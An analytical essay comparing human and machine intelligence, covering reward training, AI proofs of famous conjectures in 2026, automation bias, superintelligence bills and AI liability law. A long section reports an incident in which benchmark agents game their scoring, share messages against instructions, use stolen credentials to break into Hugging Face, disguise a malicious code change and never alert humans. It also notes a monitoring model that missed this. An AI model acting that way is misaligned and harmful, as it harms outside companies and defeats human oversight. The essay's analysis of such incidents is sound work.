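A program that learns only by imitating people can avoid their occasional mistakes, but not the mistakes that most of them share. Suppose a program learns chess only by predicting the moves of strong players, and always picks the most common move. In a position where 60% of the players find the best move, the program will play it every time. It can therefore beat most of them by avoiding their individual lapses. But where only 5% of them find the best move, the program will never play it.

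Reward makes successful moves more likely, whether or not a person would have played them. Suppose a model solves one kind of problem once in 1,000 attempts, and each round of training multiplies its odds of success by ten. After three rounds it succeeds half the time, and after four about 91% of the time.

The method needs some early successes. A model that succeeds only once in a trillion attempts will almost certainly never earn a reward, so it will have nothing to learn from. Developers therefore start with a model that has learned from human writing and let it practise on easier problems first.

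In 2017, David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind compared learning by imitation with learning from reward in the board game Go. They trained one network to predict the moves of human experts. Another, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself, beginning with random moves. The first network remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but within a day AlphaGo Zero was the stronger player. Later that year, their AlphaZero learned chess in the same way, given only the rules. After four hours of training, it had passed Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time. In a match of 100 games, AlphaZero won 28 and drew the rest.

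A chess game's winner is determined by the rules, and programmers can run tests to see whether code works. Software can check a mathematical proof if the model writes it in a language such as Lean, where every step has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, so an argument that only sounds convincing will fail. People still have to check that the Lean statement means what mathematicians intended, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* points out.

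A check that is easy to run is also useful after training, because it lets thousands of agents try different approaches and discard the ones that fail. Without it, someone would have to read thousands of plausible proofs to find the right one.

### The mathematical results of 2026

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong user djbinder ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. In the previous six months, during a wave of AI results, 32 of the top 100 were solved. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in a single year was four.

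Among the top 300 problems, only a fifth of AI's results were counterexamples, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. So most of AI's results on these problems did not come from finding a single case that refutes a general claim.

| Date (2026) | Result |
| --- | --- |
| May | OpenAI's model disproves the Erdős unit distance conjecture, about points in a plane |
| July | Claude Fable finds a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in higher dimensions |
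| August | OpenAI's Astra solves ten open problems, using about $2,000 worth of tokens |
| 8 September | OpenAI's agents solve the Navier–Stokes problem |
| 6 October | OpenAI releases 722 manuscripts on 372 problems |
| 26 October | OpenAI's model proves the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension |
| 20 November | Levent Alpöge and Claude prove the Riemann hypothesis |

The results for May and July come from Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, and August's from OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports the Kakeya proof.

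The October release is the best evidence of how little guidance a model can need. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and it solved or made progress on about 9% of them. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the prompt told the model to solve the problem even if it was open. An average solution took only as much computing as three hours of reasoning by OpenAI's public models. OpenAI has not said which problems the model failed to solve, according to *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (Hindustan Times, 2026), so outsiders cannot tell which kinds of mathematics are hard for it.

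OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day of their release because of a sign error and revised 14 others, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports. None of the three had a Lean proof. About 42% of the main results have one, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

Some of the machines' results relied more on people's work than they first appeared to. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting August results used recent ideas by mathematicians without properly citing them. OpenAI had said that nobody had made progress on the problems for at least a decade, but later corrected that claim.

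### What people and machines contributed to Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a flow that starts smoothly can "blow up", meaning its speed grows without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's agents proved that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. This solves the problem as the Clay Mathematics Institute stated it.

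Two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had developed the strategy behind the result. As Tao (2026) explains, they repeatedly add small, fast ripples to an existing flow. The flow amplifies the new ripples until they dominate it, and then the next, smaller set begins to grow. If each stage took half as long as the one before, infinitely many stages would take only twice as long as the first, so the speed could become infinite at a definite moment. But combining all the stages could require an outside force that is not smooth, which the Clay Institute's version of the problem does not allow.

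OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company's agents overcame this. Staff gave different versions of several famous problems to separate groups of agents. Nearly 100 agents, working for about 50 hours, first solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler solution. They also used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to collect each group's best ideas and pass them on. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. A researcher at the company said the computing cost several million dollars.

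| Part of the work | People | AI agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The problem | Wrote the equations in the 19th century and stated the prize problem in 2000 | |
| Earlier theory | Developed the strategy of adding ever smaller ripples | Solved the related Euler problem |
| Direction | Chose which problems to pursue, moved agents between them and had ideas passed between groups | Chose and tried approaches |
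| The proof | | Found a flow that blows up under a smooth force |
| Checking | Built Lean and its library | Translated the proof into Lean in 17 hours |
| Importance | Decided that the question deserved a million-dollar prize | |

The translation into Lean was itself a considerable achievement. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), earlier projects to put major proofs into Lean needed teams of volunteers. But a study led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean proof does not match its written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version still solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

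People contributed a great deal to this result, but a doctoral student gets much the same help from their field and supervisor in proving a first theorem, and we still credit the student with the discovery.

The credit is disputed for another reason. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge had spent about a year extending Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work with the help of several AI models, including OpenAI's. About 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement, they announced that the Euler equations blow up under a smooth force. OpenAI acknowledges that it began its effort after hearing rumours that turned out to be about them. In a public statement, Buckmaster raised the possibility that OpenAI's models had benefited from the drafts the pair had entered into its tools. He found it suspicious that OpenAI had solved the version with an outside force,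 which almost nobody else was working on. He also said he was not accusing anyone and did not know whether OpenAI had used their data.

OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before it was public. Its staff had assigned groups of agents to every version of the problem, which would explain why some worked on the version with an outside force. OpenAI said that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. It has also said that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model.

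Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) points out that the dispute affects whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work. The dispute is less relevant to whether machines can go beyond people. Buckmaster and Alpöge had an unverified proof for a somewhat easier version of the Navier–Stokes equations but no proof for the full equations, so the agents could not have copied the full result from them.

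### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis says where the zeta function equals zero. The locations of these zeros determine how closely mathematicians can estimate the number of primes up to a given size. Alpöge's proof with Claude filled 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, two groups of Lean specialists confirmed that it was correct. They used software to check that the theorem matched the formal statement in Lean's shared library, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes how people wrote that statement before the proof existed.

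In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge's account of working with Claude. Mathematicians had long ago proved a counterpart of the hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers. Sergei Stepanov's version of that proof uses functions that equal zero several times over at the same point. Mathematicians can detect these repeated zeros by differentiating, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number.

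Alpöge steered the work towards combining two ideas that had succeeded in a simpler setting. He and Claude then tried to imitate the repeated zeros with a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Claude proposed a chain whose length was the square root of the range of numbers under study, or about 1,000 lifts for numbers up to a million. Alpöge wrote that this suggestion would make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and that Claude "far outpaced" him towards the end. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that he does not yet understand every argument in the proof.

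There is some evidence that the November proof contains new ideas. In March, the mathematician Terence Tao said that proving the hypothesis would almost certainly take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. In October, OpenAI's model proved a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, told Hindustan Times (*AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, 2026) that the October proof combined many familiar ideas, but that the November one looked completely different to him at first glance.

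The proof also depends heavily on what people already knew. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, writes that it appears to use the full power of modern work in two advanced areas, the Langlands programme and arithmetic geometry. But it also built on work by another company's AI, since Alpöge's timeline begins with a result that OpenAI's model had produced in October.

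It is still unclear how much people will learn from the proof. Others have cut it to 300,000 lines of Lean and then, with extreme compression, to 76,000, according to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*. The shortest version is less than a two-hundredth of the original length, so nearly all of the original was unnecessary. Leading mathematicians are beginning to understand the proof.

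### Is a machine that discovers things still a surrogate?

Someone who accepts Andler's distinction between problems and situations can say that these results don't refute his argument. The Riemann hypothesis is a precise statement with a definite answer, so it is the kind of problem he would expect a machine to handle. People had also decided it was worth proving.

Many mathematicians add that solving problems is not the main purpose of their field. In *Slopocalypse*, Peter Woit of Columbia University calls solved problems a proxy for what really matters, new understanding. In September, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the top prizes in mathematics, warned in an open letter that AI companies might close off lines of research without producing new techniques or questions. In *AI being great at math makes human mathematicians more valuable, not less*, the economist Filipe Campante asks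 what use knowledge is if people cannot understand it well enough to apply it.

These are good reasons to want more from AI than proofs, but they give us little reason to think less of what it did. Mathematicians prized the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expected a proof to require deep new ideas. If a person had proved it, few mathematicians would have called the proof mere problem-solving.

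Machines may also have begun to choose some of their own questions. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis but had found a new result about the zeta function while trying. Claude offered to write it up and recommended that a number theorist check it. Several mathematicians suggested that OpenAI's model had posed some of the questions answered in the company's October manuscripts, because they doubted that anyone there had thought of questions that were so specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer when *Scientific American* asked. But even if the model can pose questions, it may not be good at choosing interesting ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 of the manuscripts in his area and found only seven relevant.

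The results are a much bigger problem for Collins and Thorne, who hold that the intelligence is in the people whose words a model has absorbed. Nobody had written a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for Claude to absorb. Collins and Thorne could classify the work as "hypernormal science", the set puzzles they accept machines can solve, but that category would then include what many people regard as the hardest thinking anyone has attempted.

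Andler's own view is safer, because he always allowed that a surrogate could outdo the original in some respects. But he also listed independence from human intelligence among the goals that AI researchers had given up, and training by reward has restored much of that independence. We can still reasonably call the machines surrogates if we mean that they work differently from us and have nothing at stake, but we can no longer reasonably infer that they cannot discover anything people have not.

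### Fields without a cheap check

In most fields, checking an answer takes far longer than in mathematics. A new drug needs years of trials. A government that changes its tax system cannot rerun the decade under the old system, and nobody can repeat Roman history to test an explanation of why the empire fell.

Even in science, an early check can favour the wrong theory. Copernicus put the Sun at the centre of the planets' orbits, but his model predicted their positions less accurately than Ptolemy's older Earth-centred model. Training that rewarded accurate predictions would have favoured Ptolemy. In his interview *Terence Tao*, Dwarkesh Patel argues that better theories survive such periods through a mixture of judgement and rules of thumb that nobody understands well enough to turn into a reward.

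Defector suggests that AI will have more trouble in fields that are further from pure deduction. In physics, for example, experiments have to decide between equally consistent theories. Defector also cites an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens and failed to produce a realistic quantum theory of gravity. This is weaker evidence, because no physicist has produced one either.

Where no automatic check exists, developers can use human judges. A machine trained this way can still surpass what people produce, because people can often recognise better work than they could do themselves. If each of 101 judges independently picks the better of two reports 60% of the time, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if they share a bias, such as a liking for confident prose, and each picks the better report only 40% of the time, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time,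 and further training would make the reports worse.

Mathematics is a useful test of whether skills transfer, because a good explanation is much harder to check automatically than a valid proof. Machines that excel at finding proofs have explained them badly. Buckmaster called the first machine-written proof of the Euler result "the most horrendous I have ever read". Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of OpenAI's October papers if a stranger had emailed them to him.

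Outside mathematics, METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found that people were reporting many more software flaws in 2026, and that AI was clearly responsible for much of the increase in some projects. The rise was generally smaller for the most serious flaws. This is good evidence that AI can make discoveries in another field, but a tester can usually find out quickly whether an attack works, so it doesn't show that AI can do this when results are hard to check.

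The best evidence of transfer comes from fields that require judgement but where the right answer eventually becomes known. A general-purpose model diagnosed difficult simulated cases much better than generalist doctors did, and AI systems nearly matched professional forecasters in the summer of 2026. Researchers can score machines on these tasks against known diagnoses or past events, so developers could also use such cases for training. In 2026, models were still worse than good human specialists at work with no answer to score against, such as writing a research report or choosing which study to do next.

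## Why does the difference matter for using and governing AI?

People who overestimate how much machines resemble humans tend to trust them when they shouldn't, while people who assume machines are weak because they are different tend to put poor safeguards on them. Both mistakes do harm whether or not superintelligence is near, and lawmakers risk writing both into law.

### Trusting a machine as if it were a person

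If someone answers a hard physics question correctly, we assume they can also do simple sums. That assumption works for people because human abilities tend to go together, but it often fails for language models. For *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan collected about 19,000 examples of people seeing one answer and judging whether the next would be right. Where mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them, because people trusted the more capable models on questions those models got wrong.

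A more accurate AI assistant can lead to more mistakes if its user stops checking the answers. Suppose one assistant gets 20 of 100 questions wrong, so its user checks every answer and catches 18 of the errors, leaving two. Another assistant gets only five wrong, so its user stops checking, and all five errors remain.

Experiments suggest that many people do stop checking an AI's answers. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people reasoning puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. Some people could consult an AI assistant, which the researchers had secretly set to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. People with the assistant scored 25 percentage points higher than people without it when it was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Paying people for correct answers did not remove the effect.

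Training may not remove automation bias either. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning*). Doctors who received sound AI advice scored 85% on the test cases, while those whose advice contained planted errors in half of the cases scored 73%. Good models make far fewer errors in ordinary use, so these experiments show how people respond to wrong answers, not how often AI misleads them.

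Trusting a chatbot too much is different from believing it has feelings, though the two are easily confused. In a survey of 300 Americans by Colombatto and Fleming (2024), about two-thirds thought ChatGPT might have some degree of conscious experience. But when Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) let 410 people revise their answers after seeing a model's advice, those who credited it with more conscious experience were, if anything, less likely to follow the advice, while those who thought it more intelligent were more likely to. Telling users that a chatbot is not conscious may therefore do little to stop them from relying on it too much. Showing them where it fails would probably help more.

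Attributing feelings to chatbots carries other risks, such as confiding in a product or growing attached to it. In *Evidence shows AI systems are already too much like humans*, Peter, West and Riemer (2025) report from a review of research that the latest chatbots communicate at least as well as most people. They worry about a machine so "seductive" that users do not realise it is artificial. Daley and Johnston, of Western University in Canada, want developers to stop designing AI to seem human. They say the real danger is this illusion, not a future takeover, but both dangers could be real.

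### Harm without a human mind

An essayist in the magazine Persuasion uses the difference between people and machines to argue against banning superintelligence. The essayist writes that intelligence is a subjective judgement, like beauty, so comparing machines with people is "a fool's errand". The essayist also calls it preposterous to think that machines will form their own goals and decide to exterminate us.

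Machines can be dangerous even though no single scale measures both people and machines. An agent can do serious harm if it is competent at something dangerous and pursues a goal that differs from what people wanted. It doesn't need hatred, ambition or a fear of death, and it doesn't need to invent the goal itself. Developers reward agents for results they can measure, such as passing a test, but they also want agents to meet many conditions that nobody wrote down, such as not breaking into another company to pass. A weak agent that pursues only the score will usually fail harmlessly, but a stronger one can find ways to get the score that its developers never thought to forbid.

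Machines' differences from us can make this worse. A person given the same assignment would have a lifetime's sense of what is out of bounds and a fear of prison. Machines can also be copied. If a manager proposes a crime to five hundred employees, somebody will probably report it because they have different backgrounds and loyalties, but five hundred copies of one model may all go along with it.

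### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking exercises. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified weakness and bring back a hidden code as proof. The agents were supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

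The trouble began with exercises that nobody could solve. ExploitGym's creators estimate that in 30 to 40% of the benchmark's exercises, the specified weakness does not lead to the code. Greenblatt (2026) reports in a summary that agents stuck on these exercises looked for ways to cheat, and within four hours had found a general method of working out the codes.

The agents could have handed in the codes and received full marks. But they had read a paper about the benchmark and concluded that an automatic grader would study their records and reject any code obtained the wrong way. OpenAI was not using such a grader, but the agents spent days trying to fool it, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. They reached private records and code before Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. Most of the leading agents had stopped running the day before, and METR does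 not know why.

The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data, on the grounds that it would be manipulative, although the group was already using stolen credentials. Of 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for some hours before the attack, over 90% joined in. METR's search found between three and six that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

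Words like "recognised" and "considered" here describe what the agents wrote and then did. Hugging Face's security staff faced the same problem whether or not the agents experienced anything.

### A sign of superintelligence or a security failure?

Live Science reports that Elon Musk cited AI systems hacking outside companies and solving open mathematical problems as signs of the singularity. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the attack's investigators, writing in a personal capacity, called it "a major warning shot" and possibly the last one we will get.

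Others saw poor security. Jon Crowcroft told Live Science that OpenAI had not isolated the agents properly, though engineers routinely do this elsewhere, and dismissed the hacking as tedious automation. Gary Marcus said that OpenAI's ordinary safety filters would have prevented it. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter called the incident "a gross failure of security governance", according to The Week. They argue that we are tempted to mistake a security problem for an awakening because AI systems talk like us.

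METR's account gives the security reading a good deal of support, although OpenAI had excluded the quality of its safeguards from the investigation. OpenAI says its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. On 26 June an agent gained administrator access to an internal system, and in early July heavy traffic from agents made that system fail. OpenAI paused several tests, fixed the weakness, wiped the system and restarted on 7 July. By the next day, agents were leaving each other messages again. OpenAI had also turned off its filters against hacking to measure what the models could do, and METR thinks the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

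The agents' mistakes also count against the idea that they were superintelligent. They misunderstood how OpenAI was scoring them, and by 13 July they had found no general way to fool the grader they imagined. Some spread confident theories that soon proved false. One proposed a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and treated their silence as consent.

But Crowcroft's description understates what the agents did. They divided the work among themselves, passed notes to successors and adopted digital signatures after one agent accidentally posted under another's name. Some gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the rest. METR believes that together they achieved things that a single agent of similar ability could not have, even if it ran for a very long time. Crowcroft also said they obtained nothing confidential, which is hard to reconcile with METR's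 finding about private records.

Weak security explains how the agents could attack Hugging Face, but not why they did. If OpenAI had isolated them perfectly, they would still have tried to attack, but failed. Other companies had similar problems. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during testing, and Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company. The evidence therefore best fits a third reading, in which fairly capable agents pursued a score in ways their developers did not want, and defences were too weak to stop them.

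Nobody outside OpenAI can yet say how training produced this willingness, and METR did not have permission to investigate the question. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigators to be able to trace such behaviour to particular training runs, a task that could take weeks or months. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* wanted a law that, after serious incidents, would require the kind of access US transport-accident investigators have.

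The investigators also had to trust a machine more than they wished. They had six days to study about 1,300 records, most of them extremely long, so they gave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attacking agents. It made errors that they missed for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as a routine test. METR found no sign that the model had lied but could not rule it out. The essay in Persuasion says that users can now "eavesdrop" on a chatbot's thinking, which makes computers more transparent than ever. The agents' reasoning did reveal a great deal, but there was far too much of it for people to read.

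### What should people build?

Daniel Andler, who regards AI as a surrogate for human intelligence, wants developers to stop imitating people. In his book he argues that humanity needs powerful, docile and versatile tools, not pseudo-persons with an inhuman kind of thought. This would help with over-trust, since people could more easily judge a tool by its results if it did not imitate a person. His advice is harder to apply to agents. Customers want an agent that keeps going when its first attempt fails, and OpenAI called the model behind most of the July attack "highly persistent". A docile agent would have to stop at limits that nobody had spelled out, and no developer yet knows how to train that reliably.

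Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect people to stay in control of AI by fairly ordinary means. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that a new method changes the world only after companies turn it into products, people adopt them and organisations rearrange their work, a process that took decades with electricity. They also argue that even a very intelligent system need not be powerful, because people can limit its access, monitor it and install ways to shut it off. They prefer policies that build resilience, the ability to absorb and correct many kinds of harm, to policies designed around one predicted catastrophe. A legal scholar notes in a review on the website Jotwell that they oppose only safety laws they consider too aggressive, such as the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and not laws against present harms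 such as deepfakes.

They made testable predictions, including that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections. That was still roughly true in the summer of 2026, when a team of professionals and a team of AI systems finished almost level.

Critics have mostly attacked the word "normal". *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* argues that the future systems Narayanan and Kapoor imagine would be nearly AGI, which is hardly normal. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens objects that AI could spread gradually and still be quite unlike earlier tools, but adds that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be right for other reasons. The two have since conceded part of this in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, writing that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title and that they never meant to play down the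 work of adapting.

The July attack supports their advice to limit access and monitor closely, which OpenAI needed to do, more than their reassurance about slow adoption. The attack came from inside the company during testing, and a research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of it. Slow adoption by customers doesn't protect against such an attack, because a developer can run thousands of copies of a new model as soon as it exists.

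The economist Glen Weyl, of Microsoft Research, thinks superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in corporations, democracies and religions. The Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* reports his argument that engineers who picture AI as a separate machine build worse systems, because a system cut off from people is less useful and lacks the feedback that would keep it stable. He would rather build tools that help groups understand themselves, such as Polis, which Taiwan's government has used to show people where opposing camps agree.

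Weyl's definition is too wide to help anyone decide what to prohibit, because it also covers democracy. But his point about feedback fits what happened in July well, when the agents had plenty of feedback but none from people. They took requests from one another, asked one another for permission and treated the group's approval as authority.

Supporters of a ban think such remedies would come too late. A system that could outwit everyone might also evade anyone who tried to correct it, so there might be no second attempt. The main drawback of a ban is that it could also stop work that would save lives. An essay in Persuasion gives the example of AI that might design either a dangerous virus or a vaccine against it. How much useful work would be lost depends largely on what lawmakers choose to ban.

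### Defining superintelligence in law

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have tried to draw that line in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that they announced the bill on 3 September 2026, before releasing its full text, and Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) covered its unveiling on 23 September. The bill would ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had set safety rules, and punish violations with up to 20 years in prison for individuals and forced dissolution for companies.

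Sanders and Casar changed their description of superintelligence after announcing their bill. The summary released with the announcement, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks. Current models arguably do that already. The later press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, requires a system to exceed human performance across "most domains". That is closer to what researchers mean, but a court would have to decide how to count domains. For example, AI has passed people in mathematics, which could count as one domain or as three if algebra, geometry and number theory are counted separately. Both versions also cover any system able to disempower humanity, however it performs elsewhere.

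The bill would also ban systems with any of six "precursor" characteristics, which are traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system. The first characteristic is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that the sponsors say today's models can automate such research, so the bill would outlaw systems already in use. The criminal penalties would cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

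The objection is strong, but some rule of this kind is hard to avoid. If a superintelligent system would be too dangerous to control, a ban has to take effect before one exists, and a ban that early will also cover some useful systems. A numerical threshold, such as the doubled rate of progress used in Anthropic's safety policy, would be clearer than "greatly". But estimates of Anthropic's own speed-up vary too widely to be a good basis for a prison sentence.

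The bill had not become law by early December 2026, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January unless both chambers pass it. Reason reports that Casar now wants the next Congress to consider a "skinny bill" aimed only at AI that builds better AI.

Another approach is to regulate expected harm and leave intelligence undefined. Anthropic has proposed a bill that would let the government block a model that posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The government could act without deciding whether the model was superintelligent or had a mind, but someone would have to foresee the danger. The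 threshold is also so high that the Hugging Face attack would probably not have met it.

### Who pays when an agent does what nobody asked?

The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties, and would put government evaluators inside AI companies (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, December 2026). It is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

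Existing law offers several ways to think about an agent, and they lead to different results. The table simplifies the usual common-law rules, which vary from place to place.

| If courts treat the agent like | Who pays | What the victim has to show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An employee | The employer | The employee did wrong in the course of the job |
| A product | The manufacturer | A defect caused the harm |
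| A wild animal | The keeper | The animal caused the harm |

Comparing an AI agent to an employee is the most humanlike comparison, but it could be the worst for victims. Employers usually do not pay for harm that workers cause while pursuing their own ventures, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote that they were acting outside their assignment. A developer could cite that statement in its defence.

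Several proposals treat AI as a product instead. A model state bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would treat developers as the manufacturers of their models, unless someone else had substantially altered the models. The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March, would also introduce product-style liability and treat a business that substantially modifies a system as its developer, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). It is hard to say what counts as a defect, because nobody programmed the agents to attack Hugging Face, and customers pay for the persistence that drove them.

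The rule for wild animals avoids that question. A zoo pays when its tiger escapes and mauls someone, regardless of how good the fence was or what the tiger intended. A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would apply similar strict liability to catastrophic harm from frontier models, so victims would not have to prove negligence, a defect or a lack of human control. Developers would then have good reason to look for dangerous behaviour before it harmed outsiders, though some might also hold back useful products. Strict liability works only if the developer can pay, so it suits a break-in at another company much better than a disaster that would bankrupt the developer.
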